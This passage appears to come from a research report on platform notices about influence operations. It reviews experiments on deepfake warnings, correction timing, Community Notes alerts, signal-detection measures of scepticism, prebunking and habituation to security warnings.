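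A larger follow-up also found a partial effect. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, ran two experiments with 1,250 people each, in which a deepfake witness accused a politician of a hit-and-run. Warned participants were less inclined to think the politician guilty than unwarned ones, but more inclined than people who had not seen the video. The second experiment added a voiceover that introduced the witness as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. Together, the warning and the voiceover cut the video's effect by only about half.

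Real politicians may face the same problem. PsyPost described an experiment in two countries in which viewers found deepfakes of politicians far less believable than genuine articles, but the videos still damaged the politicians' reputations.

### The continued influence effect

The continued influence effect is people's tendency to keep relying on false information after a clear and credible correction. It matters for any notice sent after exposure, which is meant to stop people from using information they have already absorbed.

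Spearing and colleagues think their warning may have only partly worked because people build a mental model of an event and don't like gaps in it. In the hit-and-run experiment, the story had a victim, a white car and an unknown driver, and the fake witness identified the driver. The warning cast doubt on that identification without offering another. People fill such a gap with whatever information they have, even if they know it is unreliable.

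The other explanation is that people seem to remember both the false claim and its correction but forget the correction sooner. Someone who fully accepts a notice in May may remember only the original claim by July.

Each explanation suggests something a notice should contain. To fill the gap, a notice should give the recipient another account of what happened. For an influence operation, the company can often explain that many people seemed to agree because one operator wrote the replies to make an opinion look popular. DISARM's disclosures fit this idea because they told people the chatbot's aim, but Spearing and colleagues list an explanation of the motive among the additions to deepfake warnings that researchers have yet to test. To help with memory, a notice should repeat the original claim beside the correction. *Timing matters when correcting fake news* (Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues,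 2021) cites evidence that repeating a false claim makes a correction work better and rarely reinforces the claim, which researchers used to worry about.

Combining a correction with a general warning may also help. Spearing and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which telling people that AI systems can make errors did not by itself reduce the effect of a misleading AI-written article, but the warning and a later correction together eliminated it.

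### Before, during or after reading

Brashier and colleagues ran the most direct test of when to correct people. They showed 2,683 people 18 true and 18 false headlines from social media and asked how accurate each one was. Some participants saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, some alongside it, and some immediately after rating it. A control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without tags.

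| When people saw the tag | Mistakes one week later, compared with no tag |
|---|---|
| Before the headline | 7 per cent more in one experiment, 6 per cent fewer in the other |
| Alongside the headline | 9 per cent fewer |
| Immediately after the headline | 25 per cent fewer |

The researchers think that a tag shown after the headline works as feedback. A reader who has just judged a headline true is surprised to learn that it is false, and surprise helps memory. A reader who sees "false" first may barely take in the headline, and so may not connect the tag with the claim when it appears again.

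This suggests that a platform gains little from marking a post as false just before the user reads it. It doesn't contradict the evidence for inoculation, because a one-word tag gives people no argument to practise on.

The 25 per cent figure is too optimistic for direct notices, though. Tags shown after a headline and tags shown alongside it reduced belief in false headlines by similar amounts. The late tags did better overall mainly because they raised belief in true headlines. A notice about an influence operation has no true headlines to confirm, so the experiment supports warning people during or after exposure without clearly favouring either. Some evidence suggests the late tags worked less well on headlines that suited the reader's politics, which could be a problem for notices about partisan personas.

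Participants also saw the late tag moments after the headline, once they had formed a definite opinion of it. People who scroll past a post form weaker impressions, which Brashier and colleagues expect would shrink the advantage of correcting afterwards. A longer delay could conceivably help, because students sometimes learn more from delayed than immediate feedback, but students usually remember the question. Twitter never named the account, so the recipients of its 2018 emails had nothing comparable to remember.

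It is even less certain how long a correction lasts. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* tracked people for two weeks after they saw warnings about fake political headlines. It found that the warnings helped briefly, but partisan bias returned with time.

### The alerts that X and Meta already send

X and Meta now tell people after the fact that something they engaged with was misleading. The alerts come from Community Notes, a system in which volunteers write short corrections to posts. A note appears publicly only if contributors who usually disagree rate it as helpful.

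Twitter, now X, began sending alerts on 21 February 2023. Social Media Today reported that anyone who had replied to, liked or retweeted a post would be alerted if it later received a note. X later extended the alerts to its most popular posts. According to Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026), the alert goes out only after the note has been visible for 24 hours. Musk announced in July 2026 that X would send a chat message instead, which is harder to ignore than a notification. The Saudi news site Akhbaar 24 then reported that the messages had started, from an account called @NoteUpdates.

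Meta added alerts in 2025. According to its *Community Notes* page, they go to "some people" who engaged with a post before it received a note, including those who reposted it, commented on it or asked for a note. The page doesn't mention people who only liked the post. Few alerts can have gone out at first, because only 6 per cent of the 15,000 notes written by the time Meta introduced the feature, or about 900, had appeared on posts, according to Tech Digest.

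These alerts are the closest working system to a direct notice about misleading content. The recipient can open the post and read the correction, which links to its source.

Neither company seems to have published any measure of whether the alerts change what people believe or share. The available evidence is about the notes themselves. Engadget cites a study of 237,180 posts with notes, and their reposts, published in *Nature Communications* in May 2026. It found that notes generally slow a post's spread once they appear, but often arrive too late for the early stage, when the post spreads fastest. Many people have already read and shared the post by then, which is a good reason to send the alerts, but the study doesn't show that the alerts work.

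Community Notes also work better against false claims than against fake personas. Volunteers can check a claim about a vaccine, but they can't see the technical evidence that a persona like Ani is fake. The Burke Institute's operators also used advertisements, and Meta doesn't allow notes on those. When a platform removes posts, any notes or labels on them disappear too.

The delivery system is therefore more useful than the notes. If Akhbaar 24's report is right, then by August, when X announced that it had found about 200 suspected Chinese accounts posting about data centres, it could already send a private message to everyone who had engaged with a given post. Messaging the people who had replied to those accounts would have required different text and a saved copy of the posts, but probably little new engineering.

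X or Meta could also test cheaply whether the alerts work by withholding them from a random tenth of the people due to receive one. A week later, the company could count how many people in each group had deleted their repost or shared the same claim again, and ask a small sample what they now believed.

### What to put in a notice, and when to send it

The evidence best supports a notice that shows recipients the actual post or exchange, identifies the deception in it and explains what the operators wanted. No experiment has tested exactly this notice on social media. DISARM comes closest, and research on continued influence separately supports repeating the original claim and offering another explanation. Little evidence supports a notice that only reveals the use of AI or asks people to be careful.

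A company that is unsure who ran an influence operation can often still describe the operation's immediate aim, such as making an opinion look more common than it is. This explanation is incomplete, but it gives people something true to replace what the warning discredits.

The strongest evidence on timing favours warning people while the conversation is still going on. For a platform, this means warning them before the takedown, which risks alerting the operators. After a takedown, the evidence supports prompt correction, but it covers only corrections made within moments of exposure. Extending it to a notice sent within days seems reasonable. A notice that arrives several months later may still be worth sending to people who had long exchanges with a persona, if it includes a copy of what both sides wrote.

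## Do warnings make people distrust genuine content as well?

General warnings often make people trust genuine content less, usually by a small amount. In several experiments, telling people that fake headlines or videos exist lowered their belief in real ones about as much as in fake ones. Warnings about particular items have mostly lowered belief in those items alone. These experiments used headlines, political videos and invented claims. Participants were not told that an account they followed belonged to an influence operation, so the results are only a rough guide to the risk from a direct notice.

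Because most of what people see online is genuine, even a slight rise in suspicion of everything can cause far more mistakes than it prevents.

### Better judgement or more suspicion?

Psychologists separate these two effects with signal detection theory, which grew out of studies of radar operators in the Second World War, as Stafford explains in *Helping people spot misinformation*. An operator had to decide whether a blip was an aircraft or static. He could catch every aircraft by calling every blip an aircraft, but he would then raise false alarms over static. Similarly, a reader can catch more fake posts either by getting better at recognising them or by becoming more suspicious of all posts.

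Two proportions describe how she is doing. The hit rate, H, is the share of fake posts that she calls fake. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of genuine posts that she calls fake. The theory assumes that every post gives her some impression of fakeness, and that fake posts give a stronger impression on average. The impressions form two overlapping bell curves, one for fake posts and one for genuine posts, and she calls a post fake when its impression passes her threshold. Two formulas then separate her skill from her suspicion:

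- Discernment: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- Response bias: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. Discernment is the distance between the two curves, and a d′ of 0 means that she is guessing. Response bias is the position of her threshold. The lower c is, the more readily she calls things fake. (Many researchers, including Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, count calling true news true as a hit. This leaves d′ unchanged and reverses the sign of c.)

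Suppose that 10 of the 1,000 posts in a feed are fake, and that readers doubt 60 per cent of the fake posts and 20 per cent of the genuine ones. Their ability to tell the two apart (d′) is about 1.1, and their response bias (c) is about 0.3. A warning then makes them more suspicious without improving their judgement, and they doubt 75 per cent of the fake posts. Because d′ is still 1.1, they also doubt about 34 per cent of the genuine posts, and c falls to about −0.1.

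| | Before the warning | After the warning | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake posts doubted, out of 10 | 6 | 7.5 | +1.5 |
| Genuine posts doubted, out of 990 | 198 | About 334 | About +136 |

The warning looks like a success to anyone who counts only the fake posts. But readers now doubt 136 more genuine posts in order to catch 1.5 more fake ones, and a post that they doubt is slightly less likely to be fake than it was before (2.2 per cent, down from 2.9). The warning is worth sending only if:

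value of catching one fake ÷ cost of one mistaken doubt > (genuine posts × rise in F) ÷ (fake posts × rise in H)

Here the right-hand side is 136 ÷ 1.5, so catching one fake post would have to do about 90 times as much good as one mistaken doubt does harm. Warnings about most influence operations seem unlikely to meet that standard, since the Russian tweets of 2016 seem to have done little to change anyone's mind. A mistaken doubt may also do very little harm, as when someone scrolls past a stranger's honest opinion, or a great deal, as when someone ignores a real report about a polling station.

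The result depends heavily on the share of fake posts. If a tenth of the feed were fake, the same warning would break even if catching one fake were worth about 8 mistaken doubts. This supports sending warnings only to people who had contact with an operation, since fakes probably make up a larger share of their feeds.

A notice that names the accounts can avoid the trade altogether. Suppose the platform names the accounts behind five of the ten fake posts. Readers already doubted three of those five and now doubt all of them, so they catch two more fakes. H rises to 80 per cent, F stays at 20, and d′ goes from 1.1 to about 1.7. Readers don't need to become more suspicious, because the platform has given them evidence that they could not have got from the posts. (The formula for c also changes, from 0.3 to 0, simply because H is higher, so a company testing such a notice should look at F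 directly.)

This assumes that readers believe the notice and that it doesn't make them warier of anything else. If F rose by a single percentage point, readers would doubt ten more genuine posts, which might well outweigh the two fakes. An experiment would need roughly 25,000 judgements in each group to detect a change that small. Few academic studies collect that many, but a large platform easily could.

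### People already doubt too much

Pfänder and Altay pooled 67 papers with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. In 298 of 303 comparisons, people rated true news as more accurate than false news, often by a wide margin. But in 203 of the 303, they made more mistakes about true news than about false news. Psychologist Bertram Gawronski's group similarly found that bias more often makes people doubt the truth than believe falsehoods, according to the John Templeton Foundation's *Gullibility's Mirror Image*. A warning that raises suspicion would therefore worsen most people's existing tendency to doubt true information too much.

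*Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026), a review of this research, adds a third factor, myside bias, which is the tendency to accept information that suits one's own views. This bias matters for warnings about influence operations because most operations take a side. A voter who learns that foreign accounts have been praising the other party might become no more suspicious overall but direct more of her suspicion at that party's real supporters. Her average suspicion across all posts would not show this shift.

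### Warnings about fake headlines and videos

*Real Solutions for Fake News* (Clayton, Blair and colleagues, 2021) reports a May 2017 experiment comparing a general warning with specific ones. The study recruited 2,994 Americans through an online marketplace for small paid tasks and showed most of them nine headlines formatted as Facebook posts. Three were true, such as Neil Gorsuch's confirmation to the Supreme Court, and six were false, including a claim that Donald Trump had plagiarised the *Bee Movie* in his inaugural speech. Some participants first read a general warning modelled on the tips for spotting false news that Facebook had just put at the top of users' feeds. Others saw tags on four of the false headlines, marking them as "Disputed" or "Rated false" by two fact-checking organisations. Participants rated each headline's accuracy from 1 to 4.

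| Warning | Change in belief in the false headlines it applied to | Change in belief in true headlines |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | −0.08 | −0.12 |
| "Disputed" tag | −0.24 | No detectable change |
| "Rated false" tag | −0.34 | No detectable change |

The general warning reduced belief in true headlines at least as much as in false ones. The worked example shows the same pattern, but the effect here was much weaker. The tags reduced belief in false headlines three or four times as much as the general warning did, without measurably reducing belief in true ones. Without any warning, 29 per cent of participants accepted a false headline as accurate, compared with 16 per cent when it carried the "Rated false" tag.

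The researchers offered two explanations for why the warning also made people trust true headlines less. It may have made people think about misleading information. Or it may have made them overcorrect, as some eyewitnesses do when they reject true details of an event after being warned that they may have heard false ones.

Specific tags may have a side effect of their own, the implied truth effect. When a platform tags some false headlines, people may assume that it has checked the others and found nothing wrong. Clayton and colleagues found no significant effect, but their sample was too small to detect the 0.03-point effect that earlier researchers had reported, and their own estimates (0.02 and 0.04 points) were close to it. An effect of 0.03 points on a four-point scale would be much smaller than the benefit of the tags. A notice that names one network could similarly make the accounts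 it leaves out look safer.

Clayton and colleagues measured belief immediately, and their sample was more educated and more Democratic than the country as a whole. They also left out the names of the news outlets, which readers outside the study can use to judge a headline.

A general warning did more damage in an experiment with videos. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, hired an actor to play a politician who wanted to require doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before using conventional medicine. In 2020 they showed 1,396 people either the real recording or a deepfake of it. Half of them saw a warning above the video that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said, with no claim that this video was fake.

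The warning made people more inclined to call the video a deepfake, by 0.5 points on a seven-point scale when it was fake and by 0.73 points when it was real. The difference between these increases wasn't statistically significant, so there is no evidence that the warning improved people's judgement. Among people who saw the deepfake, the share who correctly identified it rose from 24 to 35 per cent, which would have looked like a success without the figures for the real video.

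The researchers then repeated the test with a real politician, showing 1,925 people a genuine clip from 2002 in which Mitt Romney, a Republican, promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. The same warning raised the share who called the clip a deepfake from 24 to 35 per cent. The share who correctly said that Romney had at some point supported women's access to abortion was also 14 percentage points lower among those who had read the warning.

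The warning's position probably strengthened its effect. A reader who sees a warning about deepfakes directly above a video could reasonably take it as a hint about that video, which would make it a specific but false warning. A banner at the top of a feed might reduce trust in any one post by less, but it would apply to all of them.

Deepfakes were also rare in politics when Ternovski and colleagues ran their experiments. In this year's American midterm campaign, the Republican Party's Senate committee released a deepfake of James Talarico, a Democratic candidate in Texas, appearing to read out his old social media posts. The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) reported that its only AI label was in tiny letters in one corner. As fakes become more common, suspicious viewers reject more of them for each genuine video they wrongly dismiss. A general warning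 about political videos is therefore easier to defend now than it was in 2020, although it is unlikely to help people tell real videos from fake ones.

### Fact-checks, tips and news stories

*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken et al., 2024) compared three common responses to misinformation in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. In late 2022, 6,127 people looked at two posts on an imitation Facebook page and then rated the accuracy of three true and two false claims from 1 to 4. The posts contained a fact-check, tips for reading news critically, or a news story about misinformation. Each had two versions, one resembling current practice and one meant to do less damage. A control group saw none of them.

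| What people saw | Fall in belief in false claims, US | Extra doubt about true claims, US | Extra doubt about true claims, Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-check that stressed who made the claim | 0.35 | 0.11 | – |
| Fact-check that stressed the claim itself | 0.37 | – | 0.16 |
| Tips for spotting misinformation | 0.14 | – | – |
| Tips for spotting bias | – | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| News story about misinformation | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
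| News story adding that misinformation is not widespread | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

A dash means the researchers found no statistically significant change. They found none at all in Hong Kong, perhaps because participants there were younger.

Most of the six treatments made people doubt true claims in at least one country. Only the fact-checks in the United States clearly improved discernment, which the researchers measured here by subtracting belief in false claims from belief in true ones. In Poland the ordinary news story made it worse. (In an *Author Correction* (2024), the researchers added funding by Facebook/Meta to their declaration of competing interests. They had originally mentioned it only in the acknowledgements.)

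The tips for spotting misinformation are the closest of the six to a general warning, and they did not detectably reduce trust in true claims in either country. This conflicts with Clayton and colleagues' result, but the effects in both experiments are small enough that chance could explain the difference. General warnings therefore probably reduce trust in true claims somewhat, but not reliably.

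The news stories did more consistent damage, increasing doubt about true claims by about the same amount in both countries, whether or not they added that misinformation is uncommon. The public also learns what is in companies' threat reports mostly from news stories. Hoes and colleagues used stories about misinformation in general, and a story about a specific network might have a different effect. But a company can't assume that it avoids spreading distrust by not warning the fake accounts' followers, because press coverage of a takedown still gives a large audience something close to a general warning.

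### The dispute over prebunking

Researchers have argued about this problem most over prebunking. In *Bad News*, a browser game that takes about 15 minutes, the player acts as a fake-news publisher and learns six manipulation techniques by using them. *Go Viral!* is a shorter version about COVID-19. Early studies found that players rated fake posts as less reliable after the game. Some of these studies left ratings of true posts out of the main analysis or did not report them.

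Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed the raw data from five of these papers to separate discernment from response bias. They plotted hits against false alarms, using each point on the participants' 1 to 7 rating scale as a threshold. The area under the curve measures discernment, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect judgement. They measured bias on an index from −1 to 1, with higher numbers meaning that people call more posts false.

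| Game and number of players | Discernment before → after | Bias towards "false" before → after |
|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, 13,564 online visitors | 0.88 → 0.91 | −0.09 → 0.04 |
| *Bad News*, 96 participants | 0.73 → 0.75 (not significant) | 0.07 → 0.24 |
| *Bad News*, 58 participants | 0.88 → 0.88 | −0.16 → 0.14 |
| *Go Viral!*, 1,771 participants | 0.89 → 0.90 | 0.03 → 0.13 |
| *Go Viral!*, 151 participants | 0.86 → 0.89 | 0.05 → 0.21 |

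Bias rose clearly in every row, while discernment rose slightly or not at all. In the smaller *Go Viral!* study, discernment also rose among people who hadn't played the game, from 0.84 to 0.86, so practice with the ratings may explain much of the players' gain. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham concluded that when the true and fake items were comparable, the games made people more suspicious but no better at telling them apart.

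The largest dataset doesn't quite fit the paper's title, because the 13,564 visitors to *Bad News* got a little better at telling true from fake, although their bias increased more. But they rated only five items, and the researchers who developed the game had written the three fake ones.

Four teams of psychology students at the University of Victoria in Canada then collected new data. In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023), 353 students rated 24 false and 8 true tweets, played either *Bad News* or Tetris, and rated the tweets again. Among the *Bad News* players, belief fell by 0.58 standard deviations for false tweets and 0.51 for true ones. One of the four teams found a somewhat larger effect on false tweets, but discernment didn't change in the combined data.

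The inoculation researchers replied with a much larger analysis. *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) covered 33 experiments with 37,025 people and found that both games and videos consistently improved discernment without increasing response bias. However, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a preprint by other researchers, pooled 30 experiments with 30,530 people and found that inoculation and media literacy training left discernment unchanged and made people readier to call information false.

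Stafford, a psychologist who wrote about the dispute before this preprint appeared, found the reply from Simchon and colleagues strong but noted that all 33 experiments came from the inoculation researchers' own group. If those experiments share a flaw, such as fake items with unrealistically obvious signs of manipulation, adding more of them doesn't correct it. People could learn to spot those signs without getting better at judging real posts.

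This possibility could reconcile the two sides. A lesson about emotional language or scapegoating helps readers tell fake posts from genuine ones when the fake posts use those tricks and the genuine ones don't. Otherwise it can only make readers more suspicious. A persona such as "Ani, 25, Berlin" need not use any of these tricks, so even if Simchon and colleagues are right about manipulative news, their result may not apply to influence operations that consist mostly of false identities.

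Prebunking can also be more specific. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, a lesson on judging accuracy helped people recognise false statements that argued for delaying climate action, by about 0.11 standard deviations, and had no clear effect on how they judged true statements. Some inoculation researchers have also responded to the criticism by changing the games. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues added feedback exercises, and players' discernment improved. The preprint's pooled analysis found no benefit from feedback on its own, so feedback may help only when combined with a lesson. A direct notice is also a kind of feedback, since it tells a user that she was mistaken to trust a particular account. It doesn't tell her when she was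 right to trust someone, though, so she may conclude that she should trust fewer people.

### Trust in institutions

People can become more doubtful about individual posts without losing trust in institutions. Hoes and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted journalists, scientists, fact-checkers, traditional media, university professors, social media and the government. Most treatments had no effect on trust in any of them. Similarly, in the DISARM experiment, warnings about a manipulative chatbot reduced general trust in AI assistants on only one of four questions.

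Two posts on an imitation Facebook page are very little exposure, however. Hoes and colleagues cite earlier research in which media attention to misinformation reduced trust in science and politics, and Ternovski and colleagues cite evidence that talk of "fake news" by prominent people may lower trust in the media. Years of such coverage could reduce trust even if a single message can't.

News of election interference may also do a kind of damage that a warning about a headline doesn't. Readers can discard a false headline, but if they learn that a foreign government tried to influence an election, they may start to doubt the result, even if the attempt reached hardly anyone. Eady and colleagues thought that the largest effect of Russia's 2016 campaign might have been to convince Americans that it had worked. A notice could limit this damage by stating how many people the operation reached.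 The news story that mentioned the limited extent of misinformation caused as much doubt as the ordinary one, but it contained no figures, and the researchers suggest that a number might work better. A platform has those figures. Telling a follower of the Burke Institute that "about 200 accounts followed this page" would show her how small its audience was, which the word "Russian" alone would not.

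Nobody in the experiments was told that they had been targeted themselves. A user who learns that she spent weeks arguing with a machine may come to distrust genuine content more than she would after a warning about other people's headlines. Some members of r/changemyview reacted with this kind of distrust. But much of the damage may come from the deception itself, and not telling her only delays it if she finds out some other way.

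### Does the suspicion last?

Hoes and colleagues contacted their American participants again a week later and found that all the effects had disappeared, including the benefits. Clayton and colleagues and Ternovski and colleagues measured effects only immediately. Most inoculation researchers have done the same. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a 2023 review, covered 42 studies, 35 of which measured the effect immediately.

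The preprint on prebunking gives some reason to think that suspicion can last longer. In its pooled data, people showed better discernment three to four weeks after an intervention, but also a stricter threshold for believing content. Its interventions include games and lessons, which take more effort than reading two Facebook posts, so suspicion could last longer after them and still fade sooner after the posts.

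A single general warning therefore probably has no lasting effect on most people, good or bad. Repeated warnings are a larger worry. Ternovski and colleagues point out that people outside the laboratory may hear about deepfakes repeatedly, which could make them more sceptical than the experiments found. A company that sent a general alert with every takedown would add to that repetition. If it notified only those who had contact with each network, most users would receive no notices, and the rest might receive one every few years.

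### The liar's dividend

General suspicion also helps public figures who want to deny something real. The benefit they get from falsely claiming that genuine evidence against them is fake is called the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, report evidence from several studies that politicians may gain support by dismissing real scandals as fake. The more often voters hear that fakes are everywhere, the more plausible this excuse becomes. Ternovski and colleagues' Romney experiment suggests that a politician who wants to disown an old promise may not even need to lie, since a true reminder that deepfakes exist made many people doubt a genuine recording.

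People already make such claims without prompting from politicians. In January 2021, some of Donald Trump's supporters suggested that the video in which he conceded the election was a deepfake, although he had posted it himself. In Pennsylvania, police accused a woman of fabricating a video of teenage cheerleaders vaping to get them thrown off the team. The arresting officer said he had relied on his "naked eye", but forensic experts found no sign of manipulation.

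Influence operations let politicians do this without a video, by dismissing real critics as bots or foreign agents, and a vague disclosure makes that easier. After Facebook announced that one co-host of a 2018 protest in Washington was fake, the other organisers had to convince people they were real. X didn't name the 200 suspected Chinese accounts it announced in August, so an official who wants to ignore a town's objections to a data centre can suggest that some of the objectors are Chinese, and a resident with an X account can't show that hers isn't one of the 200. Publishing the names would let her do that, and would show people who had argued alongside those accounts which of their allies were real.

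## Would people keep paying attention to the warnings?

People would probably keep paying attention as long as platforms sent the notices only to users who had contact with an operation. People tune out warnings they see every day, but judging by Meta's own figures, hardly any of its users would get more than one of these notices in several years. The greater risk is that users swipe away a rare notice because it looks like every other alert on their phones.

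Most of the evidence comes from computer security, where researchers have spent about two decades measuring how people respond to warnings about dangerous websites and apps. Those warnings interrupt people who are about to do something, while a notice after a takedown is about something they have already seen. The results are therefore a better guide to whether people would read a notice than to what they would do afterwards.

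### Tuning out and deciding to ignore

Habituation is a decline in response to a repeated stimulus. When people first see a warning, their brains form a model of it. They then pay less attention to later warnings that match the model, without choosing to ignore them. Their attention partly recovers if they don't see the warning for a while, or if its appearance changes enough that it no longer matches the model.

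People also deliberately ignore warnings because they have learned that the warnings are usually wrong. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Herley (2009) argued that users who reject security advice are behaving rationally, since the effort of following it outweighs the harm the attacks would do to them. His examples included certificate warnings, which browsers show when they can't confirm a website's identity. As far as he could tell, all of them were false alarms. He also calculated that spending a minute a day checking web addresses for signs of fraud would take about six hours a year.

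A redesigned warning may regain the attention of users who have stopped noticing warnings, but it gives sceptics no new reason to believe it. Sceptics would respond only to more accurate warnings. The two groups are hard to tell apart because both click "dismiss" within a couple of seconds.

### Warnings in browsers and on phones

In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt recorded how people responded to about 25.4 million full-page security warnings in Chrome and Firefox over roughly two months. The data came from users who had agreed to share it. The table shows how often people dismissed the warning and went on to the site.

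| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Site may be a fake that steals passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Browser can't confirm the site's identity | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most people heeded five of the six warnings, which surprised researchers who had come to regard users as oblivious. People most often dismissed the certificate warnings, which were also the most likely to be wrong. The browsers' list of malicious sites contained very few errors, whereas an earlier study had found false certificate warnings on 20 per cent of the thousand most popular secure sites.

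People also showed some sign of fatigue with Chrome's certificate warnings. The most common type, for a certificate from an unrecognised issuer, made up 56 per cent of the warnings, and people dismissed it 82 per cent of the time. The warning about expired certificates was less than a third as common, and people dismissed it 57 per cent of the time. They also dealt with the most common type faster. Akhawe and Felt attributed this to warning fatigue, but their data fit Herley's explanation too. Chrome repeated the warning on every visit, so a person who had used a badly configured site ten times without trouble had good reason to click through quickly on the eleventh.

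*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) came closer to separating the two explanations. It reports a three-week experiment in which 102 students had to install and rank three Android apps every weekday from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to refuse any app that asked for one of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or selling their browsing data, and had warned them that they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many such apps. The students saw about five warnings a day, and roughly a third of these contained a forbidden request.

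Some students always saw the same warning, while others saw one that kept changing among 16 designs, half of them animated. Both groups at first refused 87 per cent of the requests they were supposed to refuse. By the end, the rate had fallen to 55 per cent among students who saw the unchanging warning and 76 per cent among those who saw the changing one. Changing the design gives people no information about whether a warning is accurate, so the 21-point gap is good evidence of habituation. Part of the remaining decline may have been a reasoned response, since students who broke the rule found that nothing bad happened to their phones.

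A day or more without warnings also helped, roughly doubling the odds that a student would refuse a forbidden request. In a companion experiment, 15 people looked at security warnings in a brain scanner on five consecutive days while a camera tracked their eyes. Their attention recovered somewhat overnight, but not enough to prevent a decline over the week. *From Warning to Wallpaper*, an earlier paper from the same research programme, found that people habituated less to warnings that changed, both in a scanner study of 25 people and in a test that tracked the mouse movements of 80 people on their own computers.

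People who get used to one kind of warning can start ignoring others. Egelman summarised a 2006 experiment by Amer and Maris in which people who had seen a message repeatedly began dismissing it unread, then did the same with a similar message in a different situation. In a laboratory study that Vance and colleagues reviewed, 81 per cent of participants ignored a download warning, and more than half of these blamed their daily exposure to warnings in general. Unrelated alerts can therefore make people pay less attention to a platform's warnings about influence operations.

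Later research has made habituation look less dominant. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (2018) surveyed more than 6,000 people just after they had seen a real warning. They gave many reasons for heeding or ignoring it, and neither habituation nor any other single cause stood out. Recent papers have not settled the matter. *URL Inspection Tasks* (2025) still treats habituation as a major concern, even for warnings that force people to wait before they continue. *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026) notes that most quantitative studies find that people dismiss security notices more often than they should, which some researchers attribute to habituation and others to misunderstanding.

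People's familiarity with the site or account they are warned about may matter as much as how often they see warnings. Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues found in *Your Reputation Precedes You* that people consistently heeded Chrome's malware warnings about sites they had not visited before. By contrast, someone who has followed an AI persona such as "Ani, 25, Berlin" for months already has an opinion of Ani and would have to set it aside to believe the warning.

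### Side notes and full-page interruptions

Kaiser, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation*, applied lessons from security research to misleading websites. They asked 40 students to look up facts on Google, such as the political party of Taiwan's premier. In two of the four tasks, the researchers attached a warning to one of the two news sites that had the answer. Half the students saw a short note beside the search result, and the other half saw a red page that made them choose between turning back and continuing to the site.

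Students opened the site despite the note 33 times out of 40, but got past the red full-page warning only 18 times out of 40. The note's main weakness was that people missed it. Of the 20 students shown it, 13 did not realise they had seen a warning about disinformation. Everyone noticed the full-page warning, but 7 of the 20 took it for a warning about a virus or some other danger and turned back without reading it.

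The researchers then tested eight full-page designs on 238 people recruited online. Participants consulted another source 86 per cent of the time after a warning and 19 per cent of the time without one. What the warning said seems to have made little difference. One design contained only the words "WARNING: This website is dangerous." Liberal participants learned almost nothing from it about the kind of danger, but 85 per cent of them consulted another source, compared with 87 per cent for the design they understood best. The results for conservatives were similarly inconclusive, and designs that frightened people more were not detectably more effective.

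Kaiser and colleagues suspected that friction was responsible. A full-page warning is a nuisance, and people could click another search result to get the same answer. They didn't test this directly, and they thought the uninformative designs might have frightened people enough to make up for explaining little. Other evidence suggests that people can obey a warning without understanding it. eWeek's *Google Study Shows Users Fail to Understand Security Warnings* described browser warnings that used graphics to steer people towards the safe choice. Many more people made that choice, but few understood the threat.

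Making a warning harder to dismiss doesn't necessarily make it more effective, though. Chrome's warnings about malicious sites took two clicks to dismiss and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome's users dismissed them more often. Akhawe and Felt suggested that people decide once, when the warning appears, and that an extra click after that makes little difference. If so, interrupting people works because it makes them decide.

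Friction can't change a recipient's behaviour after a takedown as it did in these experiments, because a direct notice leaves her no page to turn back from and no other search result to choose. A full-screen message could still make sure she saw the notice, which a small label or a line in a list of notifications might not. Any further effect would have to come from the information in the notice. The DISARM experiment gives some reason to think the information could have an effect, since detailed disclosures reduced a chatbot's influence on people who stayed in the conversation.

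A warning that looked like a security alert would get attention, but some recipients would probably think their account had been hacked and change their password, which would do nothing about a false persona. Others might resent seeing disinformation treated like a security threat. Seven of the 40 students said that disinformation was not a serious threat or was less harmful than malicious software, and one of them went back to try to reach the site once he realised that the warning was only about disinformation.

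### Alerts about spyware

The closest existing model for a rare notice is the alert that Apple and Google send users when they believe government-backed attackers have targeted their devices or accounts. WhatsApp, which Meta owns, sent similar warnings in 2026. According to Meta, an Italian surveillance company called ASIGINT had made a fake version of WhatsApp for iPhones. WhatsApp identified about 200 people, mostly in Italy, who may have installed it. It logged them out, warned them of the risk, and urged them to delete the fake app and download the real one.

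Meta did not report how many of the 200 users removed the fake app. WhatsApp also logged them out, so it didn't have to rely on their attention alone. The logout interrupted them and gave them a reason to find out why it had happened.

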